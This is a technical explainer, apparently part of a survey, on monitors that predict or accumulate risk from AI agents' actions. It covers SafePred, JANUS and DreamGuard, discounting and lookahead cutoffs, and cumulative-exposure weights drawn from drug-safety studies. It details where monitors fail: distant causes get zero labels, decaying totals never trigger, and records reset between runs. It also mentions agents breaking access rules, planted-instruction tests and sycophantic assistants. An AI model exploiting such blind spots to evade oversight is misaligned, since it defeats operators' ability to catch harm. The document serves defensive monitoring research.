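The driving tests also show how much the length of a step matters. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, and the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. If the probability of a collision is 1 in 100,000 at each step, the chance of a collision is 0.1% over the ten seconds that a 100-step lookahead covers, 30% over an hour and 97% over ten hours.

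Without a monitor, a simulated household agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard halted the agent at a threshold of 0.9, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard added a warning at the same threshold instead of halting the agent, it behaved unsafely in 14.1% of runs and completed 47.7% of its tasks.

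### A hard cutoff or a discount

A lookahead of h steps counts a harm at step h in full but ignores one a step later. The result can therefore depend heavily on the choice of h, as in Brorholt and colleagues' task with the two roads. Discounting instead reduces the weight of a harm gradually the further away it is. A harm d steps away is multiplied by γᵈ, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a harm ten steps away counts for 60% of its full weight, one 50 steps away for 8%, and one 100 steps away for 0.6%.

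Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, used discounting to train a "safety critic", a neural network that scores each action a robot might take. From a state that is still safe, the score estimates

Σ γᵈ × Pr(the first failure comes d steps from now)

and the robot may take only actions that score below a limit. The discount controls how far back from a failure the network learns to treat earlier actions as risky. The right discount and limit depend on the task, and the researchers tuned both in a practice environment where failures were acceptable. A simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to run faster, roughly a third as often as without the critic. These results don't show which discount is best, because the main experiments vary the limit and not γ.

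Together, the discount and the limit create a cutoff of their own. A harm that is certain to happen in d steps scores γᵈ, which is below a limit ε when

d > ln ε / ln γ

With a discount factor γ of 0.95 and a limit ε of 5%, the monitor allows an action that is certain to cause harm 59 steps later. For the monitor to block an action that is certain to cause harm D steps later, γ must be at least ε raised to the power 1/D, which is about 0.985 for 200 steps. If the harm is uncertain, γ must be even closer to 1.

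An operator can base γ on how long runs usually last. If a run has a 5% chance of ending before each further step, the chance that it is still going d steps later is 0.95ᵈ, exactly the weight that a discount of 0.95 gives. For runs that last n more steps on average, the matching γ is n / (n + 1). SafetyDrift's average of 8.3 steps gives a γ of about 0.892. For a critical agent with a 7% chance of a violation at each step, the discounted chance is then

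γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)) ≈ 37%

whereas without a discount it is 100%.

This reasoning only works for harms that require the agent to keep acting. The accountant's backup is missing in week ten even if the agent finished its work on the first day, so discounting by run length would greatly understate the chance of that harm. Neither SafetyDrift nor ProbGuard could learn about such a harm from recordings that end when the run ends.

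## Monitors that predict consequences before an action runs

SafetyDrift and ProbGuard calculate risk by counting what happened in earlier runs, so someone has to define the possible states in advance. A monitor can instead use a world model, a program that predicts how an action would change the agent's surroundings. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, write one prediction as

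S′ = W(S, a)

where S is the current state, a is the proposed action, W is the world model and S′ is the predicted next state. Nothing changes in the real environment while the model does this. In their example, an agent trapped in a room can either break down a metal door or crawl through an air vent. The world model predicts that the door will hold and that the vent leads outside, so the agent takes the vent.

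Three monitors from 2026 predict what would follow an action and use that prediction to decide whether to let it run. SafePred describes the action's consequences in words, JANUS forecasts what the agent will do next, and DreamGuard predicts a list of numbers that represents the state of the run.

### Errors that grow with each predicted step

A world model can predict several steps ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) points out that an error in one prediction then becomes part of the input for all later ones. If each prediction is right 97% of the time and errors are never corrected, all the predictions in a chain of 25 will be right only 47% of the time.

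Measured drift can be milder than that. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) tested two kinds of language model as simulators of text environments. About 96% to 97% of their predictions passed a state check during the first five steps, and 89% to 92% after step 25. *From Word to World* (2025) found that long simulations stayed consistent in well-structured environments, such as text-based household games, but tended to drift in open-ended ones. An office computer is closer to the open-ended kind. For agents that operate a computer, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that models identify the next state fairly reliably but are much worse at planning a whole procedure.

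*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that none removes the problem. One is to return regularly to real observations. A monitor that runs before every action does this automatically, because each new prediction starts from the actual state. But the correction may come too late. If an agent destroys the only copy of a file at step 5 and needs it at step 45, an accurate prediction at step 6 cannot restore the file.

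### SafePred's forecast in words

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, avoid the long chain of predictions by asking for the distant outcome directly. Before each action, a language model receives the contents of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, the last seven steps and a list of safety rules. It then predicts two things:

- the immediate change on the screen
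- the longer-term effect on the task, such as whether the action advances it, creates an obstacle that is hard to undo, or leads away from the goal.

The model checks both predictions against the rules, lists any rules the action would break and gives a risk score. In the published examples, a score above 0.7 stops the action. The agent then receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes a different action.

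In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent setting up a Python project changes the computer's own version of Python to get the code running. The code works, but the package manager and other services depend on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system. In another, an agent deletes logs, so a later audit cannot trace what happened.

A language model probably doesn't need to simulate every step between the deletion and the audit, because it has general knowledge of what logs are for. This is an advantage of a forecast in words, but such a forecast doesn't specify a number of steps or days, so an operator can't use it to decide how long to watch for the harm.

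The forecast also depends on the rules. Chen and colleagues took each test's rules from the paper that introduced it, whereas an operator would have to write them. They found that vague rules make the warnings less reliable. They also added a general rule that every action should serve the task, and SafePred used it to stop an agent that kept clicking the same bookmark button. The repeated clicks were useless but harmless, so the risk score partly measures efficiency.

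### Three more tasks out of 44

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent built on GPT-4o, an older model. In WASP, a test that plants hostile instructions on web pages, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. They counted all the risks in WASP as short-term.

For long-term risks they used OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks. They selected 44 tasks by the type of risk, for example whether an action makes later problems harder to detect. Nobody waited to see whether any harm followed. The published percentages fit the following numbers of tasks:

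| OS-Harm tasks | Followed the rules, no monitor | Followed the rules, SafePred | Completed, no monitor | Completed, SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk (44) | 41 | 44 | 10 | 11 |
| Short-term risk (56) | 46 | 55 | 12 | 24 |

The paper reports that long-term compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%, a difference of about three tasks. If SafePred had no effect, each of those tasks would have been equally likely to change in either direction, and all three would change in SafePred's favour one time in eight.

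The paper gives the long-term completion rate with SafePred as 35.0%, but 35.0% of the 44 long-term tasks is not a whole number. The rate for all 100 tasks is also 35.0%, so the long-term figure may be a copying error. Subtracting the 24 completed short-term tasks from the 35 completed overall leaves 11 of 44, or 25%, only one task more than without a monitor.

With a simple safety prompt, the agent also achieved 100% compliance on the long-term tasks, but it completed only one of them. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. Even without a monitor, this agent completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks, so it may often have failed before reaching the risky step.

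SafePred's results also depended on which language model served as its world model. With the strongest models, the agent completed 35% to 38% of all OS-Harm tasks. With open-weight models that had no extra training, it completed only 19% to 24%, about the same as the 22% without a monitor. Chen and colleagues explain that these models often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk and blocked it. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on larger models' answers. With that model, the agent reached 94% compliance and completed 23% of tasks, although the training had used OS-Harm tasks too.

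### An outside test of the same approach

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested SafePred's style of prediction with newer models. They compared agents without forecasts, agents that could request one, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate that used the forecast.

In digital office tasks, the gate raised all four agents' scores for staying within their permissions by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one agent, from 20.4% to 33.0%, but fell for the other three. Gated agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on the digital tasks and about three times as many on the household ones.

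Optional forecasts were less useful. Two of the four agents scored worse on permissions when they could ask for a forecast. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report, received a forecast of zero risk and then broke an access rule by filing it. Qian and colleagues found similar problems even when forecasts were accurate. In their interactive tasks, the world model was a copy of the real environment, yet most agents did slightly worse on average with access to it. These results favour a monitor that can block an action, rather than a forecast that the agent may ignore or misread.

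Zhao and colleagues also checked the predictions separately, using recorded runs. They asked models whether the current action was risky, and whether the actions up to five steps later would be. Several models missed many more risky actions when predicting later steps than when judging the current one, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy can stay high because most actions are safe. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that calls everything safe is 95% accurate but catches none of the risky ones. The test was stricter than an operator needs, though, because the model had to identify the exact step, and a warning of harm in five steps is still useful if the harm comes in four.

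In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the gate's risk decisions but replaced its explanations with irrelevant text. One agent's permission score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The explanations helped this agent finish its tasks, but the safety improvement did not depend on them.

They also reversed the forecasts, so that the gate tended to block safe actions and pass risky ones. The same agent's permission score rose to 90.1, while its completion score dropped to 13.7. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without a completion score.

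A final experiment replaced the forecast with a trial run of each action in a copy of the environment. One agent's permission score rose by about ten points, but two other agents scored slightly lower than they had with ordinary forecasts. Knowing the result of the next action doesn't prevent a violation that depends on what the agent does afterwards.

### JANUS forecasts the agent's next moves

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model called Vanguard to read the task and the run so far, and write three to six sentences about what the agent will probably do next. Vanguard then reads this forecast together with the run and chooses "safe", "potentially unsafe" or "unsafe". Only an "unsafe" verdict stops the agent.

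In their main example, an agent sets up software that calculates lighting for a video game and depends on a particular graphics driver. Later, to train an AI model on the same computer, the agent plans to install a newer driver that would break the lighting software. To predict this, the monitor needs a record of the earlier job. During training, however, Vanguard received at most 6,000 characters of a run, roughly a thousand words, so the record of the lighting job could easily be missing.

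For training, the researchers generated simulated runs, cut them at important decisions and had GPT-5.5 summarise what came next. This gave 75,180 examples. Vanguard earned a reward for each forecast:

reward = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness

Similarity measures how closely the forecast matches the summary of what came next. Usefulness measures how often Vanguard's verdict is correct when it is given the forecast. The researchers set λ (lambda) to 0.5, which gives both equal weight.

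They tested several versions on 570 tasks from LPS-Bench, which covers planning by agents that use computers and includes risks from delayed consequences. The attack success rate is the share of tasks with an unsafe result, even where the user meant no harm:

| Version | Attack success rate | Approximate number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.842 | 480 |
| Vanguard trained without forecasting | 0.211 | 120 |
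| Vanguard trained with forecasting, but judging without a forecast | 0.163 | 93 |
| Full system | 0.075 | 43 |
| Full system given a summary of the true future | 0.053 | 30 |

The full system prevented about 437 unsafe results, and the version trained without forecasting prevented about 360. Most of the benefit therefore came from training a judge on suitable examples. Adding forecasting removed almost two-thirds of the failures that remained. If the system had been given the true future instead of a forecast, it would have prevented only about 13 more, so better forecasts would add little on this test. The researchers trained and tested each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

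Training forecasting and judging separately resulted in an attack success rate of 0.484, much higher than without forecasting. A forecast can apparently mislead the judge if it leaves out information the judge needs.

Xiong and colleagues did not report how often Vanguard stops harmless work on LPS-Bench. On AgentDojo, the test with planted instructions, the agent completed 68% of harmless tasks both with and without Vanguard.

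They also limited how much of each run Vanguard could see:

| Share of the run seen | LPS-Bench | AgentLAB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.498 | 0.200 | 0.141 |
| 50% | 0.279 | 0.173 | 0.072 |
| 75% | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.062 |
| 100% | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.054 |
| No monitor | 0.842 | 0.288 | 0.166 |

AgentLAB consists of attacks that unfold over several exchanges with the agent. The whole run may include the harmful action, so the 0.075 doesn't measure how far ahead Vanguard can predict. The 25% row is a better guide because Vanguard had only the first quarter of each run. It prevented about 41% of the unsafe results on LPS-Bench but only about 15% on AgentDojo. Early warning is possible for some harms, but most of the evidence arrives later. An operator should therefore repeat the forecast throughout a run instead of relying on one check of the agent's plan at the start.

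### DreamGuard's three-step limit

Lin and colleagues designed DreamGuard to be fast. A language model converts each observation and action into numbers, and a small neural network uses them to keep a summary of the run so far. Before an action, the network predicts how the summary would change and calculates two scores, which estimate whether the action is itself a hazard and whether the run is heading towards one. DreamGuard blocks the action if the first score is high, and holds it if the combined score is high. Each check took 25 milliseconds on average, whereas SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests.

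To train the longer-range score, the researchers gave every step a label y. If the first hazard comes d steps later, the label is

y = 1, if d = 0

y = exp(−(d − 1)/ρ), if d is between 1 and K

y = 0, if d is greater than K

K is the furthest distance at which a step counts as a warning sign, and ρ (rho) controls how quickly the label shrinks with distance. Lin and colleagues set K to 3 and ρ to 1.5, which gives these labels:

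| Steps until the hazard | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0 |

Like Wilhelm and Kao's one-step labels, these mark a distant cause as harmless. If an agent shortens the backup retention at step 5 and the only copy of a file disappears at step 45, steps 42 to 44 get positive labels but step 5 gets 0. Training on more recordings of this kind would only reinforce the network's prediction that shortening the retention is safe. K therefore limits what the monitor can learn about distant harms, however large the network is. The researchers tried only 2 and 3 as values for K.

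Raising K to 40 would not be enough, because with ρ at 1.5 the label for step 5 would still be practically zero. A label of 0.1 at that distance would require a ρ of about 17. But the formula depends only on distance, so every step shortly before the loss would get a higher label than the change that caused it, even if the agent was only reading a calendar. To train a monitor to recognize causes that far back, someone has to identify the responsible step and label it.

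### Early warnings on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

DreamGuard intervened before the first hazard in 96.3% of unsafe runs from SafetyDrift's data, but in only 34.8% of those from ASSE-Security, a test with data leaks, credential abuse and planted instructions. The researchers trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds only on SafetyDrift's data, so part of the difference is due to its early warnings transferring poorly to new tasks. ASSE-Security's hazards are also mostly immediate, which may give fewer early signs.

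The result on SafetyDrift's data is doubtful, because the type of task almost determines whether a violation occurs there. DreamGuard receives the task instruction, so it could recognise a communication task and warn early. This would explain why its warnings came 3.63 steps ahead on average, even though the labels treated any step more than three steps before a hazard as safe. However, DreamGuard wrongly flagged only 3.7% of safe runs, compared with 11.8% for a rule that uses the task type alone. This suggests that DreamGuard does slightly more than recognise the task type, but the figures fit a test with only 27 safe runs, in which case the difference is about two runs.

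In Lin and colleagues' example of a long-term risk, DreamGuard gave no early warning. An agent updating a software package read several files and then proposed contacting an outside package index, the step labeled as the hazard. DreamGuard's combined score was 0.007 one step earlier, although the training label for that step would be 1. The score rose to 0.921 only when the agent proposed the contact. DreamGuard held the action in time, but a monitor with no lookahead might have done the same.

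In both tests, SafePred flagged a higher share of safe runs than unsafe ones. It flagged 44.4% of safe runs and 37.0% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift's data, and 30.8% and 14.7% on ASSE-Security. SafePred was built for agents that work through a computer screen, with rules matched to each test, so these results may partly reflect a poor fit. They still show that its 99% compliance on OS-Harm does not carry over to other tools and tasks without further work.

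### Using short and long predictions together

Lin and colleagues removed parts of DreamGuard one at a time and tested each version on ASSE-Security. F1 combines the share of unsafe runs caught with the share of alarms that were correct:

| Version | F1 | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Warned before the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGuard | 82.9 | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| No immediate-hazard score | 52.1 | 37.5% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
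| No longer-range score | 80.9 | 83.4% | 24.9% | 25.8% |

Removing DreamGuard's immediate-hazard score hurt performance by far the most and even reduced the number of early warnings. Removing the longer-range score barely changed F1 but more than doubled the share of safe runs flagged. The longer-range score seems to help DreamGuard avoid false alarms as well as warn earlier. The researchers did not publish this comparison for SafetyDrift's data, where longer-range risk should matter more.

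Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on SafePred's 44 long-term tasks, but they compared the versions missing one prediction with the full system's results on all 100 tasks. With corrected figures, removing the long-term prediction reduced the number of compliant tasks from 44 to 41 and the number completed from 11 to 10. Removing the short-term prediction left 42 compliant and 8 completed. Both predictions may be useful, but differences of one to three tasks are too small to show which matters more.

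DreamGuard provides the better evidence, which supports adding a longer-range score to an immediate check. An operator who has the resources for only one should start with the immediate check.

### All the harms come within one task

The three monitors cover different stretches of time:

| Monitor | Lookahead | Lookback |
|---|---|---|
| SafePred | The next screen, and the rest of the task in words | 7 steps |
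| JANUS | The agent's likely next actions, as a summary | Up to 6,000 characters in training |
| DreamGuard | Up to 3 steps in the training labels | The whole run, in compressed form |

None of these tests shows whether a monitor can predict a harm that occurs weeks later. SafetyDrift's runs lasted at most 25 steps, and Zhao and colleagues' longest forecast looked five steps beyond the current action. *SEAM* (2026), another test of agents that use computers, places the risk at the final confirmation of a multi-step task, and describes OS-Harm as doing the same. Each test ends when the run does, so a monitor is not penalized for missing a harm that appears afterwards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

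A language model might still recognise that shorter backup retention could leave an accountant without a file in ten weeks. An operator could test this on past configuration changes whose later effects are known, giving the monitor only the information available on the day of each change. The test should also include harmless changes that look similar, as in *SEAM*, where every risky task has a safe twin that differs in one fact. A monitor that flags a harmful change but not its twin has probably recognised the danger, while one that flags both may flag any change to the backup settings.

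## Counting risk that builds up over many actions

Predicting each action's consequences does not help much when no single action has bad ones. In the earlier example of the contractor's account, each new permission looks routine, and the danger builds up over six months and many runs. To catch it, a monitor needs to look back over a long period and have a rule for combining the actions in that period.

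### A sum with weights

Drug-safety researchers need such a rule for patients who take a medicine for years, at changing doses and with breaks in between. One that they use is weighted cumulative exposure:

E(t) = Σ w(t − tₖ) × X(tₖ)

Here X(tₖ) is the dose a patient took at time tₖ, t − tₖ is the age of that dose, and w is the weight for a dose of that age. The sum runs over all doses up to time t. In a plain sum, every weight is 1. Kelly, Salter and Pratt (2023) point out in *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology* that using a plain sum means assuming old and new doses affect today's risk equally, even after the patient has stopped taking the drug.

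An operator can apply the formula to an agent by treating the monitor's risk score for each action as the dose. Suppose the agent grants access once a day, the monitor scores each grant at 0.02, and the alarm goes off above 0.5. With a half-life of seven days, each grant counts in full on the day it is made, half as much after one week, and a quarter as much after two.

| Day | Latest score | Moving average | Sum with a 7-day half-life | Plain sum |
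|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 14 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 26 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 1.80 |

No single score comes near the threshold. The moving average stays at 0.02 because it measures the risk of a typical action, regardless of how many there have been. The sum with a half-life loses 9.4% of its value each day and gains 0.02, so it levels off at about 0.21, where the loss equals the gain. Even with two grants a day, it would level off at 0.42, and the account could collect more than 700 permissions in a year without an alarm. Only the plain sum passes 0.5, on day 26. A half-life of 30 days would delay the alarm to day 37, and any half-life under about 17 days would prevent it.

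### How long each act keeps contributing

The seven-day half-life fails in this example because it treats a permission as if it wore off. An open permission is as useful to a fraudster on day 100 as on day 1, so its weight should stay at 1 until it expires or someone revokes it, then drop to 0. The plain sum is correct only while every permission stays open. If each permission expired after 14 days, no more than 14 would be open at once and the correct total would level off at 0.28, but the plain sum would still set off the alarm on day 26.

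The weight should therefore match how long each act goes on contributing to the harm. For some common kinds of act, that suggests the following:

| Act | What remains afterwards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Granting a permission | The permission, until someone revokes it | 1 while it is open, then 0 |
| Sending personal data outside the company | The recipient's copy | 1 indefinitely |
| Sending requests to a busy server | The extra load, for a few minutes | A half-life of minutes |
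| Renewing a prescription | The effect on the body, which may outlast the drug | Taken from medical data |

*FinHarness* (2026) describes a monitor for finance agents that uses the last five risk scores to decide whether a cheap or an advanced language model should check an action. It also keeps a decaying running total for the session. This short memory should work for a burst of suspicious requests, but if dozens of other actions come between access grants, the last five scores never include more than one grant. The monitor also has a risk signal for amounts above 100,000 yuan, but a customer who repeatedly moves 90,000 yuan would not trigger it.

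A total that never fades can grow large even if the agent does nothing wrong. If a monitor gives each routine action a score of 0.001, the total for an agent that takes 100 actions a day will pass 0.5 within a week. SafetyDrift's risk state, which never resets during a run, has a similar drawback. An operator can avoid this by keeping a separate total for each harm and adding only the actions that contribute to it.

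The total is also not a probability, since it reaches 1.02 on day 51. If each grant had an independent 2% chance of causing harm, the chance that harm had occurred would pass 50% only on day 35. The contractor's grants are not independent, because the danger comes from holding two particular permissions together. The account could receive both in its first week, when the total is at most 0.14. A sum can catch a general build-up of access, but a known dangerous pair needs its own rule, such as a check that no account can both register and pay a supplier.

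### Estimating weights and windows from data

When researchers don't know how quickly a drug's effect fades, they can estimate the weights from records of doses and outcomes. They choose several candidate windows, which limit how old a dose can be and still count. For each window they fit a smooth curve of weights, which usually falls to zero at the window's far end. They compare the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for models that fit the data closely without too many adjustable parameters. Differences of less than 4 points mean little, while differences of 10 or more are important. If several windows fit about equally well, Kelly and colleagues recommend the curve that makes the most clinical sense.

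Guilloteau, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time-varying cumulative bevacizumab exposures on survival*, did this for a cancer drug. They reanalysed a trial of 382 patients with advanced bowel cancer, 320 of whom died. Their weights describe how long a benefit lasts, but the calculation is the same for a harm.

| How the model counts past doses | AIC |
|---|---|
| Not at all (only the patient's trial group) | 2208.2 |
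| Plain sum | 2205.7 |
| Estimated weights, two-year window | 2133.1 |
| Estimated weights, one-year window | 2121.3 |
| Estimated weights, 120-day window | 2102.0 |
| Half-life of 20 days | 2096.3 |

The 120-day window fitted much better than windows of one or two years, and doses more than three weeks old had almost no effect on the current risk of death. Simply adding up the doses fitted hardly better than ignoring them. The model with the lowest AIC used a half-life taken from earlier studies of how long the drug stays in the blood. An operator who knows how long an action's effect lasts may therefore not need to estimate a curve.

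That knowledge has to be good, though. Kelly and colleagues found two studies that fixed the weights in advance, and in both, the weighted measure fitted the data worse than conventional measures of exposure. The weighted measure fitted better in 10 of the 11 studies that estimated the weights and made the same comparison, and equally well in the other. The method's developers co-wrote about half of the studies that estimated the weights, so other users may have less success.

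A close fit does not show that the doses caused the outcome. The half-life model implied that patients who kept to the schedule had an 88% to 97% lower risk of death than patients with no recent doses, while a pooled analysis of trials put the benefit of adding bevacizumab at 16%. Guilloteau and colleagues suspect that the model's estimate is so high partly because patients close to death are often too ill to receive the drug. An operator's records could mislead in the same way. If staff pause an agent whenever something looks wrong, few actions will come just before each discovered harm, and recent actions will seem to protect against it.

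The best windows in Kelly and colleagues' review range from 30 days to 25 years. For the effect of steroids on serious infections in people with rheumatoid arthritis, a three-year window fitted best. Recent doses mattered most, but doses from two and a half years earlier still had some effect.

Swami, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Corticosteroid Use and Risk of Adverse Events in Metastatic Hormone‐Sensitive Prostate Cancer*, provide an example in which older doses still add risk, but less than recent ones. They studied 24,857 patients and compared steroid users with people who had taken none in the past year. Taking 5 mg a day raised the risk of muscle and bone problems by 6% after three months and by 15% after twelve. The latest three months therefore added about two percentage points each, and the nine months before them about one point each. The researchers chose the one-year window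 by how well it fit heart and circulation problems and used it for every other harm, so it may not be the best window for muscle and bone problems.

Few operators will have enough incidents to estimate weights for an agent. The simulations that Kelly and colleagues cite support using the AIC particularly when there are more than 500 events, and hardly anyone will record that many cases of the same harm. Most will instead have to reason from how long an act's effect lasts. They can still try several windows on old records and see how much the alarms change.

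### Natalizumab and the 24th dose

Natalizumab (Tysabri) is a multiple sclerosis drug that patients usually receive every four weeks. In rare cases it allows a common virus to cause progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. Symptoms begin on average 28 months after treatment starts (Jia 2026, *Progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*). The risk grows with the length of treatment, especially beyond about 24 doses, and also depends on the antibody index, a blood measurement of the patient's antibodies to the virus.

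The manufacturer's current guidance, Biogen's *Physician Information and Management Guidelines for Patients With Multiple Sclerosis* (2025), gives the following risks per 1,000 patients who have the antibodies and have not previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system.

| Months of treatment | Index up to 0.9 | Index 0.9 to 1.5 | Index above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
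| 13–24 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 25–36 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 37–48 | 0.4 | 2 | 7 |
| 49–60 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 61–72 | 0.6 | 3 | 10 |

Each figure applies to the year ahead. A patient with a high index who has completed 24 months of treatment has a risk of 3 in 1,000 over the next 12 months. The table therefore takes the whole treatment so far into account to estimate risk for the next year, and a monitor for cumulative harm could do the same. A patient with a high index who continued for all six years would have a total risk of about 29 in 1,000.

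The number of doses predicts risk poorly without the index. A patient with a low index has a lower risk in the sixth year (0.6) than a patient with a high index has in the second (0.9). Stopping treatment for everyone after 24 doses would take an effective drug away from many low-risk patients. Similarly, 26 permissions on a test account may matter less than five on an account that can move money, so an operator should set a lower threshold for the second account.

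The index can also change. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) cites a study in which 10.9% of patients without antibodies developed them during treatment, and it reports advice to retest about every six months. An operator should likewise recheck from time to time what each account can reach.

Natalizumab also shows that the weight on each past dose has to follow the drug's effect rather than the amount left in the blood, although the two happened to match well for bevacizumab. Natalizumab's half-life is only about 11 days, according to Glenn and colleagues. Weights based on it would make the total level off within a few months of regular treatment, yet for patients with a high index the sixth year is 50 times as risky as the first.

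The risk also doesn't simply follow the number of doses. In a US analysis that Biogen summarises, patients who had moved to a dose about every six weeks had a 94% lower risk than patients who stayed on the four-week schedule, though they had received only about a third fewer doses over the last 18 months of treatment (13 instead of about 20). The analysis was retrospective and the six-week group had only three infections, so the true difference could be much smaller. The risk may also stop rising eventually. For patients with antibodies and no earlier immune-suppressing drugs, Tysabri's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* lists a risk of 4 in 1,000 for months 49 to 72 and 2 in 1,000 for months 73 to 96. Perhaps many of the most vulnerable patients have stopped treatment or fallen ill by then.

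### Knowing the risk did not lower it at once

The antibody test entered the US prescribing information in January 2012. Nearly four years later, Werner and Huang (2016), in *Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus*, found only a modest reduction in PML incidence. Yet the test's antibody index identified most of the people at risk: 84% of PML cases in controlled studies had an index above 1.5.

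Biogen's researchers replied with a longer data series. Campagnolo, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical analysis of PML incidences of natalizumab-treated patients from 2009 to 2016*, found that PML incidence was still rising, but more slowly. It rose each month by 0.067 cases per 1,000 patients before September 2013 and by 0.027 afterwards. The researchers could not say what caused the change.

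Part of the delay probably comes from how they measured incidence. Dividing all cases so far by all patients so far keeps old cases in the figure, so it changes slowly even if new cases become rare. Yearly figures show the change more clearly. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy Incidence and Risk Stratification Among Natalizumab Users in France* (2020) reports that incidence rose by 45.3% a year until France introduced its advice on reducing the risk in 2013, then fell by 23.0% a year until 2016. Sweden had a national surveillance programme, and by the end of 2018 its rate was about one-sixth of the global rate, according to Multiple Sclerosis News Today's *Drop in PML With Tysabri Use in Sweden* (2021). Swedish doctors were also using another drug more, so the programme may not fully explain the lower rate.

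A risk estimate prevents harm only if it changes what someone does. On the EMA's advice, doctors treating multiple sclerosis with natalizumab inform patients about the infection again at the 24th dose and ask for written consent to continue, even if the patients feel well (Clerico, Artusi and colleagues, 2017, *Natalizumab in Multiple Sclerosis*). An operator could similarly ask someone to reapprove an account's permissions after every 25 grants, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

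### People who use an AI system for months

Harm can also build up in the people who use an AI system. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that safety work concentrates on catastrophes and identifiable incidents, and so underestimates harms that develop through everyday use. They call this "trajectory neglect". Their "trajectory" is a whole history of AI use, which may include many sessions, not just one run of an agent.

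In their example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same story until the person finds it harder to consider any other.

Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate, and the evidence they cite is mixed. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that repeatedly using a sycophantic AI system, one that agrees too readily, for three weeks made people less satisfied with real-life interaction. Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and found no significant effect of the assignment. Participants who used the chatbot more tended to do worse, but they chose how much to use it, so people who were already struggling may have used it more. The bevacizumab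 data had the same weakness, because a patient's health affected both the dose and the outcome.

Li and colleagues also warn that a change in a user is not itself evidence of harm. People often ask for advice because they want to change their minds or habits, and studies of AI companions report short-term reductions in loneliness. A monitor that added up every shift in a user's opinions would also flag users who were being taught well. The operator first has to define a bad outcome, such as a patient no longer consulting doctors, and then find out whether using the system makes that outcome more likely.

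A weighted sum is not yet very useful for these harms because it is unclear how long the effect of one flattering reply lasts. The order of events also matters. A request for personal details may be more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant, and a later answer can correct an earlier one. People also differ in how they respond, as natalizumab patients do, but there is no equivalent of the blood test to distinguish between users. Li and colleagues suggest looking instead for specific patterns, such as repeated unjustified agreement or steadily narrower recommendations. Researchers still have to test whether these patterns predict harm.

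### Keeping a record between runs

*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can miss harm spread across runs if it resets its record or lets it fade between them.

Carrying a record over need not take much space. With a half-life, the monitor can store one total for each account, along with the date of its last update:

new total = old total × 0.5^(days since last update / half-life) + new score

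A monitor may need no history to count open permissions, because the access system already lists them. But a single total doesn't show which actions to undo, and the operator can't recalculate it with a different half-life. Both tasks require a record of each action's date, account, type and score. At 100 bytes per action, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day produces about 365 megabytes of records a year, so storage is unlikely to be the obstacle.

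If the operator deletes records too early, the monitor can miss risk that builds up slowly. At one grant a week, the plain sum doesn't pass 0.5 until week 26. If records are deleted after 90 days, the sum includes at most 13 grants and never exceeds 0.26.

Privacy is a better reason than storage to limit records. Li and colleagues warn that watching for gradual harm must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and ask for consent, limited retention, secure access and no more data than necessary. How much these safeguards restrict an operator depends on what the records contain. A list of a contractor's permissions reveals little that the company doesn't already know, so keeping it for several years is easy to justify, but a year of someone's conversations about their marriage or health could cause serious harm if it leaked.

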